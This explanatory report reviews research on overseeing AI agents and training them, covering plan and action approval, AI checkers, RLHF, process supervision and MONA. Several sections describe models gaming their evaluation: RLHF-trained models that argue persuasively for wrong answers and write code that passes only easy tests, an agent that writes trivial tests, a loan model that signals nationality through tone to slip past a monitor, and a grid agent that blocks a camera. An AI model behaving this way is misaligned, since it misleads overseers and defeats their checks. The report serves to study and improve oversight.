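The agent may nonetheless have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell, from 90 minutes to 65.

Self-selection weakens this comparison. The coin flips decided which side an agent took, but they didn't decide which analysts worked with one. If analysts could choose, those comfortable with coding tools would be more likely to work with the agent, and they might also have written sounder code without it. Selection would have to be very strong to explain a 49-point gap by itself, so the agent probably did prevent some flaws, though we can't tell how many from these figures.

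If the benefit is real, people can defer to the agent and also do better work. The agent would prevent mistakes on questions that have a right answer, but it would also decide questions that don't have one. A cooperative that wants a competent analysis would gain from this, but one that hired a particular expert for their judgment would get less of that judgment than it would expect from seeing the expert's signature.

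In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), twenty professionals with varying experience in data science thought aloud while using an agent on a hiring test from a major US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less, and used the time to break the task into parts and closely check the agent's output. The study was small, and because participants chose how much to delegate, those with weaker skills may have delegated more and also been worse at recognising bad work.

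Expertise seems to have helped these professionals, but it made no reliable difference in Anthropic's trial. The results are compatible because knowing statistics gives an analyst reason to reject a method only if the method is invalid.

### Approving a plan

A person can approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, rather than following the work closely. The *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, in which editing made plans slightly worse on average, also tested whether people could tell a faulty plan from a sound one. He, Demartini and Gadiraju gave online participants six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then turned each step into an action.

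One group of participants could edit the plans, a second could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers had rated the six plans from 1 to 5, and three scored below 5. The table covers the 63 people in the fourth group, who all judged the same plans because they couldn't edit them.

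| Task | Rating of the plan | People who distrusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 11% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 21% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 10% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 6% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 13% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 19% | 6% |

If distrusting a plan counts as flagging it, these people had an average detection rate of 14% on the three faulty plans and a false alarm rate of 13% on the three sound ones, so their distrust was almost useless for identifying faulty plans.

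That is slightly unfair to them, because the rating did not predict the outcome well either. The credit card plan had a flaw but usually worked, so most people who trusted it were right about the result. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. In the currency exchange, which is the clearest test, every run failed, yet 89% of these participants trusted the plan. The task called for two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent carried out only one action per step.

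The flaw was easy to overlook because the plan mentioned everything the user had asked for. To notice it, participants had to remember the rule from the researchers' tutorial that each step should contain only one action. One participant wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split a step in two 126 times. The currency plan needed a step split in two, and editing raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing also damaged sound plans. Among people who didn't approve individual actions, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% with edited ones.

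Across all six tasks, the average success rates were as follows.

| | Agent acts alone | Person approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The people most involved did slightly better than those who only watched, but they had a higher mental workload and were less confident in the result. None of these differences was statistically significant.

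Approving actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the mistake happened after the planning. Success rose from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the trips still went wrong even though a person approved every action. The design also limited what approval could achieve, because nobody could change the plan once the agent had started. Someone who noticed that a currency transaction was missing could not add a step for it.

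GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a current one would probably write fewer faulty plans. The participants handled imaginary money and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People may read more carefully when the money is their own. Still, the plans were short and the tasks familiar, and the people judging the plans had the full request on screen. A plan for a data analysis or a software change is harder to judge.

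### Approving single actions

Coding agents can ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions, or roughly 40 in total. Some of these only read files and may not need permission. But if all 40 needed it, and the user spent 15 seconds on each, approvals would take ten minutes.

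An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The study covered millions of interactions, according to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*

Interrupting an agent when something goes wrong takes less time than approving each action, but the two methods protect against different things. An approval request can prevent an action, but a person who has approved 200 harmless commands may approve the next one out of habit. Interrupting avoids the routine requests, but only works if the person notices the problem in time. A programmer can interrupt an agent that has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong file, but has no chance to stop one that deletes a database in a single command.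 In the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of trouble typically came about nine steps after the decisive error, so even an attentive user would often step in late.

More frequent interruptions also don't prove better oversight. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they are better at noticing mistakes, or because they give the agent longer and harder tasks in which more goes wrong. To measure how often they catch mistakes, researchers would have to know which runs needed an interruption, including those that nobody interrupted.

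Anthropic also had a model read each session to estimate whether the user or the agent made the decisions. The model attributed about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) to the user, but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

The coin-flip trial gives a reason to doubt the 70%. It is easier to tell from a transcript who stated a decision than who shaped it. If an agent argues for measuring yield per hectare and the analyst replies, "Yes, use that," a classifier might well attribute the decision to the analyst, who gave the instruction, even though the agent supplied the choice and the reasons for it.

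The same data show that users with more expertise in the task hand over more work at a time. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Hard evidence, such as passing tests, verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without getting any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

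People can hand over more work without losing control of it if they know the subject well enough to give the agent precise directions and correct it. But the evidence for this is partly circular, because the model that rated users' expertise took into account what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. A user could therefore look more expert because the session was going well.

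### How much of the work to check at once

A checker could review a few actions at a time, instead of approving each one separately or the whole plan at once. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested how the number of actions reviewed together affects AI checkers that read an agent's planned actions before it carries them out.

The researchers started with correct plans for two kinds of work, one of which was customer service for a shop. They made two versions of each plan that differed only in the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. The shop's system would still accept the wrong action, such as cancelling another customer's order or exchanging an item for one the customer hadn't requested. Six models then judged the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each version, without being told which version was correct. Because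 the error stayed the same, any change in a model's verdict had to come from the number of actions it judged and what it could see of them.

The table shows the shop results for the main checker, Llama-3.3-70B, and for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Actions checked at once | Llama: detection | Llama: false alarms | Claude: detection | Claude: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 99% | 3% |
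| 2 | 80% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 100% | 32% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 100% | 74% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Detection was highest with eight actions at a time, but with that many, Llama rejected nearly everything and Claude rejected every plan, sound or not. Han and colleagues therefore subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate. A checker that perfectly separates faulty plans from sound ones scores 100 points, and one that rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses scores 0. Llama's score fell from 60 points with two actions to 3.5 with eight, and Claude's fell from 95 with one action to 0 with eight. All six models scored highest with one or two actions, in both kinds of work.

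This is the difference between being more rejective and being more discriminative. A checker becomes more rejective when it says no more often, which raises detection and false alarms together, and more discriminative when the gap between the two rates widens. Unlike these models, the people judging plans in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment accepted nearly everything, but their score was also close to zero (14% minus 13%). Telling them to be more suspicious might have made them reject more often, as the models did, without making their verdicts any more informative.

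Shorter stretches require more checks, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose Llama reviews eight sound actions in pairs. If its false alarms are independent, it passes all four pairs with probability 0.806⁴, or 42%, so it holds up sound work 58% of the time, compared with 94% when it checks all eight at once. On the same assumption, Claude holds up sound work about 23% of the time when it checks one action at a time, compared with about 100% when it checks all eight at once.

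Checking more often also uses more tokens (units of text). Each check used about 655 tokens, plus 135 for each action it covered. Checking one action at a time therefore takes about 790 tokens per action, while checking eight together takes about 217 per action. A company that measured only token use and detection would have two reasons to choose the worse arrangement.

Checks of long stretches failed largely because the checker couldn't see the results of earlier steps. Suppose an agent plans to look up a customer's order and then cancel it. The checker can compare the order number with the lookup's result only if the lookup has already happened. The checkers had instructions not to reject a plan merely because results were missing, but rejections rose anyway. When Han and colleagues supplied the missing results, Llama's score on eight actions rose from 3.5 to 49 points.

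These are tests of models, not people, and the false alarm rates are imprecise. The rates in the table are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that they are based on only about 31 different sound plans. The comparisons in the table also cover only errors in the last action. But a person who approves an eight-step plan is missing the same information the models were, because nobody can know in advance what a lookup will return. An agent could do the harmless lookups first and ask for approval just before it cancels the order, when the person can see whose order it is.

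## Whether models should be trained on their steps or on their answers

Human judgment also shapes an AI system before anyone uses it. Outcome supervision trains a model on a score for its finished answer, while process supervision trains it on a score for each step toward that answer. The choice matters to reviewers because a model that learns from people's approval may learn to make errors that people don't notice.

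### Training on approval

When a task has a known answer, a program can score the result. For most other work, developers use human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's answers, and a second model, the grader, learns to predict their ratings. The first model then produces many more answers, the grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely.

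The grader reproduces the raters' weaknesses. If busy raters give high marks to a reply about a sore knee because it is warm and well organised, training will favour warm, well-organised replies whether or not they mention the blood thinner. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run tests. The evaluators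 earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the story model with two graders. One was trained on judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and grader | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
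|---|---|---|
| Story, task-specific grader | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, general grader | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The detection rate therefore fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30%, and from 70% to 52%. The models hardly improved at the tasks. With the task-specific grader, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

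The story model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. The programming model had been rewarded in training for passing each program's two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people typically write only two or three simple ones. In one example, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was also faulty, but it passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout made the error easier to find.

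When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. The problem had come from scoring how correct an answer looked, so scoring finished answers doesn't in itself teach a model to mislead people.

### What a replication found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup exaggerated this effect. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut each one off after a few hundred. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, judged that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The grader never saw the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the grader couldn't have recognised it, training could reward little except persuasive argument.

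Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general grader, but gave both the model and the grader the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but this time it didn't fall as the grader's score rose. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but it can't be the only reason the original model learned to exploit its grader.

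They did not repeat the tests on people, so nobody knows whether the better-trained model's remaining errors are also harder to catch. Even if they are, people might still be better off. Suppose evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Evaluators would then accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from about 24.

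The replication also covered only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They accept that training a model on human approval can reward it for misleading people, and doubt only that the original study shows how often this happens in standard practice.

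Wen's team said the limits were deliberate, because real raters with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair description of many raters, though the original paper didn't mention the limits. The study is best read as evidence of what happens when a model is trained on the approval of a grader who can't check the facts. A doctor who rates drafts without opening the patient's chart is in a similar position.

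### Scoring each step

In process supervision, people mark the individual steps of many solutions as right or wrong, and a grader learns to predict those marks. Suppose it gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95 of being correct. One way to score the whole solution is to multiply them:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.27.

Averaging the step scores would give 0.80 and hide the doubtful third step. If the final answer happened to be right, a program that checked only the answer would give full marks.

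Lucky answers of this kind do occur. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. Its answer of 12 was right, but a student reading the solution would learn something false.

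Multiplying step scores penalises long solutions. Forty steps that are each 98% likely to be right score only 0.45. Using the lowest step score avoids this, and would give 0.30 in the earlier example. In practice the choice may matter little. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that the solution a grader chose was right 78.2% of the time with multiplication and 77.6% with the lowest score.

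### Where the methods tied and where step scores won

Uesato's team at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, using school math problems. The team trained one model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

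| Training | Wrong final answers | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human step-by-step solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The methods nearly tied on final answers, and outcome supervision needed much less human work because people had to supply only a number for each problem. But a model trained on answers would reach a right answer through a wrong step on about 151 of every 1,000 problems, compared with about 89 for a model trained on human solutions. These estimates are rough because they depend on whether one or both human raters had to spot the error. The share of right answers that included a wrong step, put at 19.8% for training on answers, could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the 11.4% for training on human solutions could be anywhere from 4.8% to 18.0%.

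Uesato and colleagues also had the models produce 96 solutions to each problem and used a grader to help choose among them. With the model trained on human solutions, a grader trained on step labels cut wrong final answers to 14.1% and hidden wrong steps to 3.5%. A grader trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%. Its scores matched human judgments of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the correctness of the final answer (77%), probably because recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

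A step grader can also be used to choose which answers a person should see. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The declined problems must have included about 12 of the 14 errors per 100 problems, for a detection rate of roughly 87% and a false alarm rate of about 21%. This is far better than the doctors did with faulty drafts, but the task was much simpler.

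Lightman's team at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step scores on harder, competition-style mathematics. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, while Uesato's team had labelled only 1,560 solutions for its step grader. Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, the new step grader picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

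Those two graders had trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller graders on identical sets of solutions. The graders that scored steps did better at every training set size, though the labels here came from the large step grader instead of people. The results may explain the earlier tie, because a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of answer labels. However, Lightman's team did not use the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions.

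Their best grader still missed some plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The grader accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob then has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. Uesato's team also cautions that a model's written steps may not fully record how it reached its answer, so even correct steps are limited evidence of that process.

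### Why DeepSeek trained on answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on its answers rather than its steps. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. A program checked mathematical answers and ran tests on code. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

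DeepSeek had also tried step scores and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- it is hard to define a step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is too slow at scale;
- a learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the work.

The company found step graders useful for choosing among finished answers, as Lightman's team had, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

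The reward-hacking objection applies to any learned grader, whether it scores steps or only final answers. DeepSeek was able to avoid both kinds for reasoning tasks because a program could check the answers. For qualities such as helpfulness, it did use graders trained on preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 rounds in the final stage of training, because longer use risked reward hacking. Grading a reply to a patient is closer to grading helpfulness, because a program can check few of the things that make the reply good.

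Training on answers also made the reasoning harder for people to follow. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

### Step scores since then

Later researchers have tried to answer each of these objections. To reduce the need for human labels, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a checker by rewarding it only for correctly predicting whether a solution is right. The checker reasons about the steps before giving its verdict, and rewarding correct verdicts also improved its judgment of the steps. This extends Uesato's finding that graders trained on answers partly learn to check steps.

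*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a small number of step labels with many answer labels. Its grader tracks whether a step breaks the reasoning and whether a later step repairs it. Multiplying step scores can't represent a repair. If the fourth step in the earlier example had corrected the third, the solution would still have scored 0.27. Tracking repairs could matter for agents, which often fix their own mistakes. The new grader did better than earlier step graders at choosing solutions and in training.

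Reward hacking remains a concern when models are trained on their steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a grader which rewards plausible steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Wen's team studied the same problem in answers. *VeriGate* (2026) also advises against using learned step scores as the main reward, and uses a check of the final answer to control when those scores count. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with a program that checks each step against a declared format. Such a program could confirm that a step returned a list of drugs, but not that the list was complete.

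Step feedback can also make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). It may transfer poorly to harder material, too. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites research in which step graders usually failed on mathematics harder than their training problems, and did worse than general models that were simply told to criticise each step.

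Most of this work still concerns mathematics, but researchers have extended step scores to other fields. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores the statements in AI-written medical notes. In one example, the model writing a note on a patient with neck strain made up a plan to start ibuprofen. The grader gave that statement a score of 0.0067. It also scored the note's coverage of the problem at 0.11, because the plan left out an MRI scan. The "steps" here are parts of the finished note, so this is closer to a detailed output review than to a check on how the model worked. The scores could still help a doctor decide which parts of a note to check.

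### Approving an action before its results are known

Scoring every step doesn't remove the incentive to game the final result if training also adds up the rewards from later steps. An agent can learn to take an early action that looks harmless but makes a later score easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval that removes this incentive.

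Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards. If *r*₁ is the immediate reward and *r*₂ to *r*ₙ are the later ones, it maximises

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ.

MONA ignores the later rewards. Instead, an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and gives it an approval score *a*₁. Training then maximises

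*r*₁ + *a*₁.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of in advance.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only whether the tests are valid, so an easy set and a thorough set each get 1 point. The program then scores 0.9 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it teaches the agent to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's score alone, which is 1 for either set, so the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy.

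Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with a language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write valid but trivial tests, which earned high scores for poor programs. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests. Both models received the same feedback on each step.

In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way signalled nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed how little disposable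 income the same applicant had. The monitor almost never penalised this. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

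The remaining experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. If training counted rewards far enough ahead, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, training had to count rewards further ahead for the agent to do the task well, which brought it closer to the point where the agent also learned to block the camera.

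The approval must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application, and the agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and examines other ways to build the approval score. It notes that the method reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning if approval depends entirely on outcomes.

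MONA limits performance because the agent won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Because of this limit, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient in most cases. They see a use for MONA when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to find them.

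The method also can't prevent cheating within a single step. An agent could write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers, or make one bad action look good to the overseer. Farquhar's team therefore advises making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. In the two experiments with language models, other AI models judged the steps, so the results don't show how well people would do it. The people in *Plan-Then-Execute* approved nearly every plan, faulty or not, so their approval would have given an agent little useful guidance.
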